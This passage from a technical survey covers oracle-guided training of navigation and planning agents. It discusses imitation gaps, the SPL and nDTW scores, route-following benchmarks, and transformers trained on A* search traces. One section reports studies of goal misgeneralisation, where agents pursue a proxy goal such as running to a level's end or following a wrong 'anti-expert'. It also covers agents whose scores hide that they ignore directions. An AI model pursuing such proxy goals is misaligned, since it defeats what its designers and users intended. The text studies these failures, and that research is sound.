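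An oracle that replans also distorts the ranking, because every step back from the sign matches its new plan. With λ above 2, the agent would earn the most reward by walking to and from the sign repeatedly until the episode ended.

A teacher can also have fewer options than the agent, and then matching the teacher's actions wastes some of what the agent can do. In *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025), people demonstrated a task with a joystick that could move a robot arm in only a few directions at a time. A robot that copied them took 100 seconds, while one rewarded for progress towards the goal took 12.

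### Looking one step ahead

Choosing by the next reward alone works only if the agent can tell which state it is in, and at S it can't. A step towards a door earns 0 or −2, which averages −1, while the step to the sign always earns −2. An agent that considers only the next reward will therefore avoid the sign and guess a door.

If it looks two steps ahead, both options come to −2. They differ only when it looks at least three steps ahead, because a wrong guess ends the episode on the third step. Guessing then comes to −5, while reading the sign still comes to −2.

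The shaping theorem therefore still holds, but shaping loses one of its main benefits. Methods that rely on the oracle's values to shorten the agent's horizon would train this agent to guess. Even with a full horizon, the first trip to the sign brings an immediate loss, and the agent has to try the whole detour often enough to learn that it increases the total reward.

### Robots that search for objects

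When a robot has to find a bed in an unfamiliar house, the planner's shortest path leads straight to the nearest one, through rooms the robot has never seen. Training data still often consists of such paths. *Beyond Isolation* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve earlier navigation benchmarks, ten of which took their routes from an algorithm.

*PIRLNav* (Ramrakhya, Batra and colleagues, 2023) compared three kinds of demonstration for this task. The first was the shortest path to the nearest suitable object. The second came from a program that explored the building systematically until it detected the object and then went to it. The third came from people who steered the robot while seeing only its camera view. The sets contained 240,000 shortest paths, 70,000 exploration routes and 77,000 human routes, or about 12 million steps each.

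| Demonstrations | Success after imitation | Success after reinforcement learning, from equal starting points |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 6.4% | 43.6% |
| Systematic exploration | 44.9% | 51.3% |
| People | 64.1% | 66.1% |

These figures are for unfamiliar buildings. For the right-hand column, Ramrakhya and colleagues chose versions of the three policies that each succeeded in about 48% of episodes in the training buildings, then trained them further with a reward only for success. The differences shrank but did not disappear.

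After this further training, the policy that had copied shortest paths had a high success rate in the training buildings but did much worse elsewhere. It had probably learned where the beds were in the training buildings. Memorizing a building gives the policy the information that the oracle had, but that information is useless in a new building.

They chose the sparse reward partly because earlier researchers had found that the usual dense rewards for this task penalise exploration. Like the trip to the sign, looking into an empty room can take the robot away from the object and reduce its reward immediately.

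Good human demonstrations take a long time to collect, and these took about 2,378 hours. Ehsani and colleagues' result therefore drew attention, because their robot imitated only shortest paths. It found the object in 57.0% of attempts in unfamiliar simulated houses, compared with 36.5% for an agent they trained by reinforcement learning for twice as many hours. The imitating robot looked into rooms and turned back when it found nothing, although no demonstration showed either behaviour. Copying a planner that explored until the object came into view worked less well, at 46.5%.

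Ehsani and colleagues suggest that earlier attempts failed because they used too few buildings. To test this, they kept the number of demonstrations at 100,000 and varied the number of houses. The success rate was 43.5% with 100 houses and 57.0% with 10,000.

The number of buildings can't be the whole explanation, because the 43.5% success rate with 100 houses is far above the 6.4% in the PIRLNav experiment, which drew on a set of 120 scenes. The simulators and networks also differed. In a version of the robot that learned four tasks at once, replacing the image encoder with an older one cut success at finding objects from 55.0% to 19.6%. Shortening the observation history used in training from 100 steps to 10 cut success to 34.0%.

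The importance of memory is consistent with policy averaging. In a house, no door ends the episode, and a robot sees the rooms it walks through even if it isn't trying to search them. A policy that averages over shortest paths heads for the places where beds usually are. If it remembers which rooms had no bed, the average no longer includes routes to those rooms, and it moves on to the next likely place. Averaging can therefore produce a reasonable search when the robot gathers information just by walking, but it can't produce a detour like the one to the sign, because no shortest path includes that detour.

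### Learning from the agent's own searches

Letting the agent produce its own demonstrations is cheaper than collecting them from humans. In *Learning Goal-Oriented Vision-and-Language Navigation with Self-Improving Demonstrations at Scale*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) began with an agent trained on shortest paths and had it search for places shown in a photograph. They kept the successful searches, trained a new agent on them from scratch, and repeated the process. The agent chose these routes from its own observations, so a student with the same observations can in principle copy them without an imitation gap. Its routes passed through 4.2 rooms on average, versus 2.8 for the shortest paths.

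The success rate in unfamiliar buildings rose from 61.5% to 65.4% in the second round and hardly changed in the third. Adding 800 buildings raised it to 75.0%.

Much of that last gain could come from the extra buildings, so experiments that change only the kind of demonstration are more informative. Li and colleagues ran such experiments on two benchmarks, REVERIE and SOON, in which the agent must find a target from a written description.

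| Demonstrations | REVERIE, success | SOON, success |
|---|---|---|
| Original buildings, shortest paths | 50.9% | 46.0% |
| Original buildings, random routes | 50.9% | 42.2% |
| Original buildings, agent's own searches | 51.9% | 46.5% |
| 800 more buildings, shortest paths | 55.2% | 48.4% |
| 800 more buildings, agent's own searches | 59.4% | 50.9% |

In the original buildings, the agent's own searches raised success over shortest paths by only one point on REVERIE and half a point on SOON, but the routes became more direct. (Elsewhere the paper gives 45.0% for shortest paths on SOON, which would make the second gain 1.4 points.) The random routes were about as long as the agent's own, so the benefit doesn't come from longer routes alone. With the extra buildings, the gains in success grew to 4.2 points on REVERIE and 2.5 on SOON.

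These experiments don't compare training with and without an oracle. During fine-tuning, the agent alternated between following its demonstrations and acting for itself, but even when it acted for itself, the training target was still the shortest-path oracle's next move. Li and colleagues describe this as a balance between learning to explore and learning to correct errors. The result supports adding the agent's own searches to an oracle's advice, but doesn't show that those searches can replace it.

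### Oracles that know only what the agent has seen

A designer can also remove the gap by giving the planner no more information than the agent has. In the two-door example, such a planner would read the sign, because the expected return is 5 for reading it and 2 for guessing. An agent could copy this planner exactly, and a reward could compare the agent's return with 5, which it can achieve, instead of 7, which it can't.

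The planner also has to account for when information is worth a detour, so withholding information from it isn't enough. Many planners treat unexplored space as open and head for the nearest place where the goal might be. At S, such a planner would guess which door to take instead of making a detour to find out.

*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an oracle of this limited kind for small mazes. It sees only the four cells next to it and records them on a *belief map*, which holds everything it has observed, including in earlier attempts at the same maze. Before each move, it plans ahead on this map, counting 100 for the goal, −0.1 for returning to a known cell and 1 for entering a cell it hasn't visited, which makes it explore.

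Lin and colleagues chose that bonus by hand, so the oracle's exploration isn't necessarily optimal. They could compute the optimal strategy for a code-guessing game by enumerating every guess and every possible answer, because there were only 120 possible codes. There are far too many possible buildings to do the same for them.

They compared language models with both oracles but did not train the models on either one. The models' reward counted their successes in three attempts at the same problem, which made it worthwhile to use an early attempt to gather information. The models trained on five games that did not include mazes. In mazes, this training raised the third-attempt success rate of a model with 8 billion parameters from 22% to 55%, while training on single attempts raised it only to 45%.

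Meher, He and colleagues (2026), in *Racing the Clock*, did train on a limited oracle. Their robot has a fixed number of steps in which to find as many objects of one kind, such as chairs, as possible. One planner is given the location of every chair and only has to plan an efficient route. The limited oracle has no information about what is in a room until the robot has entered it or looked through the doorway. It uses records of other buildings to estimate what each unexplored room is likely to contain and how long it will take to search. It can therefore route the robot through an empty hallway because more promising rooms may lie beyond.

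The comparison used two copies of the same video-based navigation model, one trained on each planner's routes, with the same buildings, step budgets and number of training examples. The table gives the share of reachable objects each copy found in ten unfamiliar buildings.

| Steps allowed | Planner that knows everything | Limited planner | Student of the planner that knows everything | Student of the limited planner |
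|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 91.3% | 45.7% | 28.3% | 31.6% |
| 400 | 99.8% | 91.6% | 45.0% | 58.0% |
| 800 | 100% | 97.1% | 58.6% | 64.5% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 98.0% | 65.5% | 72.7% |

At every budget, the planner with full information did better but its student did worse. The students' 95% confidence intervals are about ±7 points and overlap, so the consistent ordering is more convincing than any single difference. At 2,000 steps, even the student of a simple program that headed for unexplored areas found more, at 68.5%, than the full-information planner's student.

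Both students remained far below their teachers. With 800 steps or more, over 90% of the better student's forward moves were over ground it had already covered. Meher and colleagues take this as a sign that its memory was now the main limit. Some of the imitation gap remained because the limited planner kept an explicit map of the rooms, while the student had to reconstruct one from video.

The comparison doesn't prove that hiding the objects caused the improvement, because the limited planner also planned room by room instead of object by object and carried out its plans differently. Meher and colleagues propose two more planners that would separate these effects: one that plans by room but has access to the contents of every room, and one that plans by object but has access only to the objects it has already seen.

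## Has the agent learned the goal or the route, and can the score tell?

A robot trained only on the trip from A to G in the nine-room maze could have learned to find the exit, to follow the oracle's route, or to head for the south-east corner, where the exit is. All three rules produce the same moves on this trip and so earn the same score, which means more training on it can't favour one over another.

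*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses *goal-environment ambiguity* to describe cases where two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. When a robot is given written directions, following them is another possible goal. A robot that arrives at the right place may have followed the directions, or it may have worked out the destination from the last few words and taken the shortest path there. If the directions always describe the shortest path, the robot takes the same path in both cases.

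### Directions that always described the shortest path

This happened in Room-to-Room (R2R), a widely used set of walking directions through scanned buildings, introduced in the 2017 paper *Vision-and-Language Navigation*. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals* (2020), R2R's makers picked two viewpoints in a building, computed the shortest path between them, and asked workers to write directions that would lead a robot along it. The set has 7,189 paths in 90 buildings, with three descriptions of each path.

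Jain, Magalhaes and colleagues (2019) point out in *Stay on the Path* that this design makes it hard to test whether an agent follows directions at all. The paths average only about 10 metres, and each is the shortest way to its end. The usual training further hid the difference between following the route and reaching the goal, because its replanning oracle led a straying agent straight to the goal instead of back to the described route.

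Earlier work had already shown signs of a problem. Jain and colleagues cite an analysis in which a trained agent did surprisingly well without any directions. Other researchers had improved their agents by adding machine-written directions whose middle parts often didn't match the path.

### One score for arriving, another for the route

The standard score for navigation is SPL, success weighted by path length. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) defines it as an average over all episodes, where a failure scores 0 and a success scores the shortest path's length divided by the length of the agent's path, capped at 1. An agent that takes the shortest route half the time and fails otherwise has an SPL of 0.5, and so does an agent that always arrives but walks twice as far as necessary.

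Normalised dynamic time warping, or nDTW, compares the whole route with a reference path. *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping* (2019) introduced it for agents that follow directions. The calculation pairs the points of the two routes in order. Every point needs at least one partner, and the pairing may pause on a point but never go backwards. Of all such pairings, it uses the one with the smallest total distance, called DTW. The score is

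exp(−DTW/(n · t))

where n is the number of points on the reference path and t is the distance from the goal that counts as success, usually 3 metres. Identical routes score 1.

The open 4×4 grid shows how the two scores differ. Neighbouring cells are 2 metres apart and distances are measured along the grid, so the shortest routes are 12 metres long. The reference path goes three cells right, then three cells up.

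| Agent's route | SPL | nDTW |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 1 | 1 |
| Up three times, then right three times | 1 | 0.18 |
| Reference route with one step back | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Reference route, stopping 4 metres short | 0 | 0.75 |

In the second row, the paired points are 0, 4, 8, 12, 8, 4 and 0 metres apart, which adds up to 36, and exp(−36/21) is 0.18. That is a harsh score for an equally short route, and it is right only if someone asked for the other route. The last row shows the opposite weakness, since an agent that never arrived gets a fairly high score. Researchers therefore often also report SDTW, which equals nDTW for successful episodes and zero for failures.

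*Following Route Instructions using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a stricter measure, counting the episodes in which every action is identical to the expert's.

### Joining paths so that the route bends

Jain and colleagues separated the route from the destination by joining pairs of R2R paths where one ended near the start of the other, and combining their directions. Paths in the new set, Room-for-Room (R4R), average about 20 metres, while the shortest way between their endpoints is about 10 metres. In one of their examples, an agent that goes straight to the goal gets a perfect SPL of 1, while an agent that stays close to the described route gets 0.17.

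They then trained the same kind of agent with two rewards. Both agents began by imitating demonstrations. The goal-based reward was a progress reward at each step, plus 1 for stopping near the goal. The route-based reward came only at the end and was 1 for success plus a score called CLS (coverage weighted by length score), which is

coverage × length score

Coverage is the average of exp(−distance/t) over the points of the reference path, where distance is measured from each point to the nearest point on the agent's route. The length score falls when the agent walks more or less than the expected distance, which is its coverage times the length of the reference path. For example, an agent with a coverage of 0.5 on a 20-metre path is expected to walk 10 metres. If it walks 30, its length score is 10/(10 + 20), or a third, and its CLS is 0.5 × 1/3, or about 0.17.

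Jain and colleagues tested both agents in unfamiliar buildings with the full directions, with only their last five tokens (words or punctuation marks), and with none.

| Reward | Directions | R2R success | R2R CLS | R4R success | R4R CLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Full | 41.1% | 47.4% | 28.6% | 20.4% |
| Goal | Last five tokens | 22.2% | 35.1% | 23.4% | 20.4% |
| Goal | None | 13.0% | 26.1% | 19.0% | 17.4% |
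| Goal and route | Full | 40.8% | 50.9% | 26.1% | 34.6% |
| Goal and route | Last five tokens | 23.2% | 35.5% | 18.9% | 25.3% |
| Goal and route | None | 14.3% | 22.7% | 15.5% | 23.0% |

The two agents performed similarly on R2R, but on R4R the agent with the route-based reward followed the described path much more closely. The agent with the goal-based reward had the same CLS when it was given only the last five tokens of the instruction, so the earlier directions were not keeping it on the path. Its SPL was nevertheless higher, at 10.2% compared with 7.7% for the route-based agent, which is the wrong ranking for a task that requires following the described path.

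The goal-based agent's low CLS came partly from wandering. Its routes averaged 32.5 metres, longer than the described paths and over three times the shortest distance. Even a random walker had a higher CLS, at 22.3%, probably because Jain and colleagues matched the length of its walks to the reference paths. The route-based agent also had the advantage of being trained on the same score used to evaluate it. But the drop from 34.6% to 25.3% when it lost most of its directions is good evidence that it used them. The timing of the rewards probably doesn't explain the difference between the agents, since adding step-by-step feedback on CLS had no noticeable effect.

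The goal-based agent acted consistently with its reward, which did not depend on following the described route. This omission had not been apparent in R2R because no route to the goal was shorter than the described one.

### Leading the agent back to the described route

*Language-Aligned Waypoint (LAW) Supervision for Vision-and-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments* (2021) made a similar comparison with action matching as a training loss. It used a version of R2R in which the robot moves 0.25 metres at a time. One oracle gave the next action on the shortest path to the goal, and the other gave the next action towards the nearest waypoint on the described route. The two oracles usually give the same action while the robot stays on the route and different actions when it strays.

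In unfamiliar buildings, the waypoint oracle raised success from 29% to 35%, nDTW from 50% to 54%, and the share of waypoints the robot visited from 41% to 47%. The gains were largest where the described route differed from the shortest one, which can happen because the described routes run through fixed camera positions. But only about 6% of the described routes had an nDTW below 0.8 when compared with the shortest path, too few to account for the whole six-point gain in success. Some of that gain probably came from better corrections after the robot strayed, or from chance. On a separate test set, both versions succeeded in 28% of episodes with an SPL of 25%. The public leaderboard didn't report nDTW, so nobody could check whether the robots had followed the directions there.

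A harder test used *Room-Across-Room* (2020), a set of directions deliberately weighted toward indirect routes, with paths averaging 27.4% longer than the shortest ones. Closely spaced waypoints raised the share of waypoints visited from 27% to 33% and nDTW from 36% to 38%. But success was at most 10% with any oracle, so this supports the idea only weakly.

### High agreement with a path the model never saw

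R2R is still in use, and its design affects how we should read recent results. *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's general-purpose model on 100 sets of R2R directions in unfamiliar simulated buildings. The model could request a camera image and reply with moves of 0.25 metres or turns of 15 degrees. It had no map, depth sensor or reference path, and Dai and colleagues didn't train it for the task. At the higher of two reasoning settings, it succeeded in 81.3% of attempts over three runs, with an SPL of 71.5%.

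The three runs produced 244 successes, which are not independent because the runs repeated the same 100 tasks. The median nDTW of the successes in each run was between 90.3% and 91.0%, but 22 of the 244 successes (9%) scored below 50%.

In one such episode, the directions led through a kitchen and a small living area to a bedroom on the left. The model went into a bedroom, checked whether its route matched the directions, and walked back to the kitchen. It then crossed the living area, entered the correct bedroom, and stopped 0.7 metres from the goal. Its nDTW was 27.5% and its SPL was 41.2%. The detour lowered both scores, even though the model made part of it to get back to the described route. An agent that ignored the directions and wandered into the right room could have received the same scores.

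The high median is ambiguous too. Most R2R routes are nearly the shortest, so an agent that knew the destination and went straight there would usually score above 80%. The model had to use the directions to find the destination, so it didn't ignore them, but 90% agreement can't show that it would take a longer route if told to. Dai and colleagues plan to test it on the Room-Across-Room directions, which would be more informative.

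### What a reference path leaves out

A route can have a perfect SPL and still be dangerous. Jain and colleagues give the example of a rescue robot whose direct path crosses an area that may collapse. A high nDTW is evidence that the robot avoided that area only if the reference path avoids it. Anderson and colleagues suggest reporting collisions, energy and time alongside SPL. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) adds that the shortest path may be slow because of tight turns, and that SPL doesn't penalise pausing or turning on the spot.

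SPL can also penalise useful exploration. Suppose the sign in the two-door example is one step further away, so that reading it takes four extra steps. An agent that reads it always succeeds in seven steps and earns 10 − 7 = 3, while one that guesses earns 2 on average, so reading is still the better choice. But the oracle's path goes straight to the right door in three steps, so the reader's SPL is 3/7, or 0.43, while the guesser's is 0.5.

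*VLN-NF* (2026) changes the score for a task in which the object named in the directions may not exist. The agent has to reach the right room and decide whether the object is there. The score combines the length ratio, whether that decision was correct, and the share of the room's objects that the agent saw. The agent therefore earns credit for looking around before answering "not found".

Errors in the oracle are harder to notice, because they can affect training and testing in the same way. *Mine Odyssey* (2026) scores agents in Minecraft against an *A\** path computed with an approximate model of how players move. Suppose such a model leaves out a gap in a wall, so the shortest path is computed as 20 metres when it is 12. An agent that walks through the gap scores 1, the maximum SPL. An agent that walks the full 20 metres also scores 1, although it should score 0.6. If the second agent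 learned the longer route from the same oracle, its test score won't reveal the error.

Song and colleagues' drones had this problem with physics instead of maps. The weakness of trajectory tracking became obvious only in a simulation that didn't use the planner's simplified equations. A changing environment also distorts the score, though less severely. For example, G2RL's detour measure counts even an unavoidable wait as a detour.

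### Capable agents that pursue the wrong goal

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is exactly right. In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one it was rewarded for. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this with simple video games in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In CoinRun, the agent jumps over obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles.

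The same happened in mazes where the cheese had always been in the top right corner during training. In another game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests with keys. It trained where keys were scarce, and when keys became plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all, although it needed only half.

These agents trained on an ordinary task reward, without an oracle. Their failure differs from that of the goal-based agent on R4R, which did what it was rewarded for. Langosco and colleagues distinguish an agent with a badly specified reward, which scores well on that reward, from one that misgeneralises, which scores poorly even on the reward it trained with.

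*Institutional AI* (2026) recounts an example closer to copying a planner. An agent that was supposed to visit coloured spheres in the right order trained alongside a red expert that did so, and learned to follow the red figure. When a red "anti-expert" visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it too, despite the negative rewards.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied which of several possible goals an agent picks up. They trained agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, and then trained some of them on a second object. They then offered each agent pairs of objects, most of which it hadn't trained on. The choices were consistent enough that a single score per object predicted which of the two an agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered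 more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in their maze, where an agent trained on a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Which feature matters more evidently depends on the details of the images and training, so designers can't rely on a general rule.

Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first stage of training survived the second. If an agent is trained first with an oracle's guidance and then without it, a habit of following the route might survive too. Brown and Young didn't test this, because their agents received only a reward at the goal and a small penalty per step.

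For oracle rewards, the closest evidence is an experiment by Luo and Cai. Their robot was rewarded along one planned path, and it never reached the goal after they blocked doors on that path. This may be goal misgeneralisation, or the robot may have lacked the skill to find another way.

### Using the oracle to find revealing cases

The simplest remedy is to train on cases where the candidate goals lead to different behaviour. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the CoinRun training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) varied the coin's position only within the last 20% of the level, and the agent then went for coins wherever they were.

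A few revealing cases may not be enough in other tasks, as Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. If the maximum return is 1 and the cheese is in its usual corner in 99% of the training mazes, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 in average return. Training that stops once a policy is within 0.01 of the best may therefore stop at this policy. In their mazes, ordinary training needed revealing levels to make up about 10% of the training levels in two tasks and about 1% in a third.

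Their solution is to train more often on levels with high *regret*, which is the best possible return minus the agent's return. In one version, a shortest-path program computes the best return exactly. If the cheese is d steps away, it is

γᵈ⁻¹

With a discount factor of 0.9 and cheese ten steps away, the best return is 0.39. An agent that goes to an empty corner and stays there earns 0, so its regret is 0.39 and the training program will choose this level again. When the cheese is in the corner, an agent that walks directly to it has a regret of 0.

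The oracle here picks the training levels but doesn't affect the reward, which the agent still gets only for completing the task. The most flexible version, with exact regret, avoided misgeneralisation in all three tasks even when only one level in 100,000 was revealing. It could not create revealing levels if there were none to start with, unless the designers allowed it to move the cheese. When regret was instead estimated from the agent's own attempts, the same method did worse than ordinary training in the task with keys and chests.

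### Tests that separate the goal from the route

A designer who can't retrain the agent can still change the environment and watch what the agent does. The table gives the expected behaviour of four agents with identical training scores, assuming they can see the change.

| Change | Seeks the goal | Seeks the goal's old location | Repeats a memorised route | Follows the described route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
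| Move the goal | Goes to the new location | Goes to the old location | Goes to the old location | Goes where the directions lead |
| Move the start | Arrives | Arrives | Gets lost | Joins the route, then arrives |
| Open a shortcut | Takes it | Takes it | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| Block the route | Goes round | Goes round | Gets stuck | Goes round and rejoins the route |
| Describe another route | No change | No change | No change | Takes the new route |

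No single change separates all four. Moving the goal, for example, doesn't distinguish an agent that seeks the old location from one that repeats a route, but moving the start does. Langosco and colleagues made both changes in a small grid. They compared how probable each path was for an agent heading for some goal and for an arbitrary policy without one. The resulting probability that the agent had a goal was over 99.9% for a path to the goal's old location, and 7% for a policy that got stuck when the start moved.

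They also ran a finer test in CoinRun. The coin had always been beside a wall, so the agent might have learned to go to the wall or just to keep moving right. When they made the wall permeable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there. But the network that estimated values during training gave its highest value to positions just before the wall, so a designer who tried to read the agent's goal from those estimates would have got it wrong.

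Success rates in such tests need a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent that made no attempt to get the coin touched it in 55.5% of test levels, because the coin was often in its way. The normally trained agent got it only 3.6 percentage points more often. Learning to avoid obstacles could explain that whole difference, so a success rate of 59% is not clear evidence of partial understanding. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes a related gap in Langosco and colleagues' definition, which requires a low reward in the new environment without specifying how low.

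A test with a blocked route also needs a control, because an agent may get stuck for lack of skill. In the nine-room maze with the extra room Q, the designer can first start the robot in Q. If it goes through D to the exit, it has the skill to get out from Q. The designer then locks the door between C and D and starts the robot in B, one door from Q. If it still walks to C and waits at the locked door, it has learned to take the route through C.

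## Do models trained on a planner's solutions learn to plan?

A robot that waits at the locked door has learned a route from its oracle but not how to find one. Language and vision models can fail in the same way, although they can learn more from a planner than its routes. A model can copy the planner's finished paths, or it can copy the planner's search steps, written out as text before the path. It can also choose its own moves and receive a reward for each one that shortens the distance-to-go.

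Most experiments on this question use mazes small enough to solve exactly, and they give the model the whole map. A failure therefore means that the model misread the map or planned badly.

### Copying the answers

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) derives what a model learns by copying paths. It treats a planning problem as a graph, in which a plan is a path from a start node to a target node. A node can be a room, an arrangement of blocks on a table or a step in a series of tool calls. Each training example gives the start, the target and the nodes of a valid path between them, and the model learns to predict the next node.

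They assume that the prediction depends only on the target and the current node, which their measurements on a small transformer support. Let N(t, c, k) be the number of times that the training data go from node c to node k on the way to target t. After training, the model gives k the probability

N(t, c, k) / (sum of N(t, c, k′) over all next nodes k′)

The model therefore reproduces how often each next step occurred with that target. If no training path to t passes through c, the formula becomes 0/0 and the prediction can be anything.

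Suppose a model learns the nine-room maze from two paths: A, B, C, D with target D, and C, D, G with target G. Together, they contain every door on the route from A to the exit, G. But no path with target G passes through A, so the model has no basis for choosing a door when asked for the way from A to G. A planner would join the two paths, but copying doesn't teach the model to do this because each training example is a single path to a single target.

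The trained model also gave little weight to some rare moves in Blocksworld, a standard planning task about restacking blocks, even though every legal move appeared at least once in the training paths.

The models in these experiments were trained on random walks from start to target, not a planner's shortest paths, but the formula holds for any set of paths. If a planner always takes the same next step from a given node toward a given target, the model learns to give that step a probability of 1 and any equally short alternative a probability of 0. The model therefore copies the planner's tie-breaking as well as its routes.

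A planner's answers also contain no mistakes, so a model that copies them never sees an illegal move marked as illegal. *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning* (2026) trained small transformers on paths through 10×10 mazes, then asked for paths between new pairs of cells in the same mazes. The answers crossed a wall 22.5% of the time. The rate fell to 9.4% when the training data also included wall crossings followed by a signal to abort, although some of the drop came from the model abandoning attempts.

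### What trial and error adds, and what it removes

Wang and colleagues took a model that had learned by copying and continued its training with reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 for a valid path to the target and 0 for anything else. They prove that this training loss is the same as the loss for copying, except that the model copies its own correct answers. Any advantage over plain copying has to come from exploration, which produces correct paths that the original data lacked.

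Suppose the maze has the extra room Q, and every copied path from B to G goes through C. Copying these paths teaches the model nothing about getting from Q to G. If the model happens to reach G through Q while practising the trip from B, it learns a route that it can use when a trip starts in Q.

The experiments used a graph of 100 nodes. The training set included about a fifth of the connected pairs of nodes, with ten paths for each pair. More training on the same paths steadily lowered accuracy on new pairs, while reinforcement learning raised it.

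The drawback is a loss of *output diversity*, the range of correct answers that a model gives. Suppose two next rooms are equally good and the model picks each half the time. Both earn a reward of 1, and each update makes the room it picked more likely. These changes cancel out on average, but when the model picks one room more often by chance, nothing restores the balance, so the probabilities drift apart. Wang and colleagues prove that the model's choices tend to keep moving away from an even split after all of its answers are correct.

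To measure the effect, they drew 100 answers for each training pair and counted the distinct correct paths. The count fell throughout training until only one path per pair remained. Accuracy on the training pairs stayed at 100%, but accuracy on new pairs eventually declined. A model that produces only one path per pair would be poorly prepared if that path were blocked.

A common remedy is to penalise the model for moving away from its behaviour before reinforcement learning. If λ is the weight of this penalty, the probability of each next step either falls to zero or settles at a value proportional to

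q₀ · exp(p/λ)

where q₀ is the step's original probability and p is the chance that the step belongs to a valid path. Suppose the model originally gave equal probabilities to a step that always succeeds and one that always fails. With λ = 0.5 it ends up choosing the good step 88% of the time, and with λ = 1 only 73%. Two equally good steps keep their original proportions. The penalty therefore preserves variety, but some of the original mistakes survive with it.

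*Q-learning*, an older method that estimates the total future reward of each possible step, avoided this trade-off. It failed almost completely when the only reward was for a correct finished path, but worked well with a reward at each step, which was 1 for entering the target and −1 for a move between nodes that aren't connected. In theory, the score of a next node then approaches 1 if the node is connected to the current one and the target can be reached from it, 0 if only one of these is true, and −1 if neither is. All valid next steps get the same score, so the model keeps producing varied paths. The model trained with Q-learning was also more accurate on new pairs than the one trained with the ordinary method.

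This step reward checks whether a move is legal and whether the exit can still be reached, but not how far away the exit is. In the nine-room maze, going west from A would score 1, just like going east, because the exit can still be reached from W. As with the perfect solver, a small penalty for every move would make west score lower than east. Tied shortest moves would still get the same score, so the variety among them would remain.

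### Copying the search steps

Copying a planner's search might teach a model how to find a path instead of which path to give. Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Beyond A\**, which introduced a model called Searchformer, by training transformers on records of A\* searches. A record has an entry for each node when A\* adds it to the list of candidates and another when A\* examines it. Each entry includes the cost so far and the estimated remaining cost, and the finished path comes at the end of the record. For the nine-room maze, the record would begin with A, then add B with a cost of 1 and an estimate of 3, and W with a cost of 1 and an estimate of 5.

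On new mazes, models that wrote out the search found a shortest path more often than larger models that wrote only the answer, even when trained on a tenth as many examples. The answer-only models did well when the training set was large and varied enough. When *A\** broke ties in a fixed way, the search-writing models reproduced its whole record exactly in over 90% of test mazes, although the records ran to thousands of symbols. To do this, they also had to learn the tie-breaking rule.

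Lehnert and colleagues then shortened the search in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto docks. The model wrote 32 solutions to each training puzzle. The shortest one with an optimal plan replaced the original record in the training data if it was shorter than that record. After three rounds, Searchformer solved 93.7% of 200 new puzzles optimally, and its searches were on average 26.8% shorter than those of *A\**. An answer-only model of the same size solved 86.8% optimally. One about 17 times larger solved 92.2%, which is within the margin of error of Searchformer's result.

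### Correct plans after invalid searches

If a model gets its path from the search it writes out, an invalid search should seldom lead to a correct path. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics* with a program that replays the written search and rejects it at the first step *A\** could not have taken, such as examining a wall. They trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch, each on 500,000 mazes of 30×30 cells. One set of mazes had no loops, while the other had randomly placed walls and could contain loops. A plan counted as correct if it was legal and reached the goal, even if it wasn't the shortest.

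They also trained models on *swapped* steps, where each maze kept its own correct path but the search steps before it came from a different maze. They then trained all the models further with reinforcement learning (GRPO). The table gives results on new mazes of the kind each model was trained on.

| Mazes | Search steps in training | Correct plans | Valid steps among correct plans | Correct plans after reinforcement learning | Valid steps among those |
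|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 98.2% |
| No loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 0% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2% | 81.1% | 89.1% | 43.4% |
| Random walls | Swapped | 89.1% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |

In the mazes without loops, almost all correct plans came after a valid search, but with random walls, nearly a fifth came after an invalid one. Correct plans were also less likely to come after a valid search as problems got harder. In a separate experiment on mazes without loops, a model trained on search records of up to 3,500 symbols solved 67.8% of new problems in that range, and 87.9% of its correct plans came after a valid search. On problems that needed 4,000 to 4,500 symbols, it solved 16.2%, and only 51.8% of its correct plans came after a valid search.

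A model that had learned *A\** should also solve an empty grid easily. The model trained on mazes without loops solved only 5 of 100 problems with no walls, and it often kept writing search steps until it ran out of space.

The result for swapped steps is more surprising. A model trained on answers alone solved only 10.0% of the mazes without loops, so adding steps before the answer helped greatly, even when they described a different maze. Repeating the experiment on random walls from a different random start gave a similar gap, with 86.8% of plans correct after training on swapped steps and 64.9% after training on correct steps.

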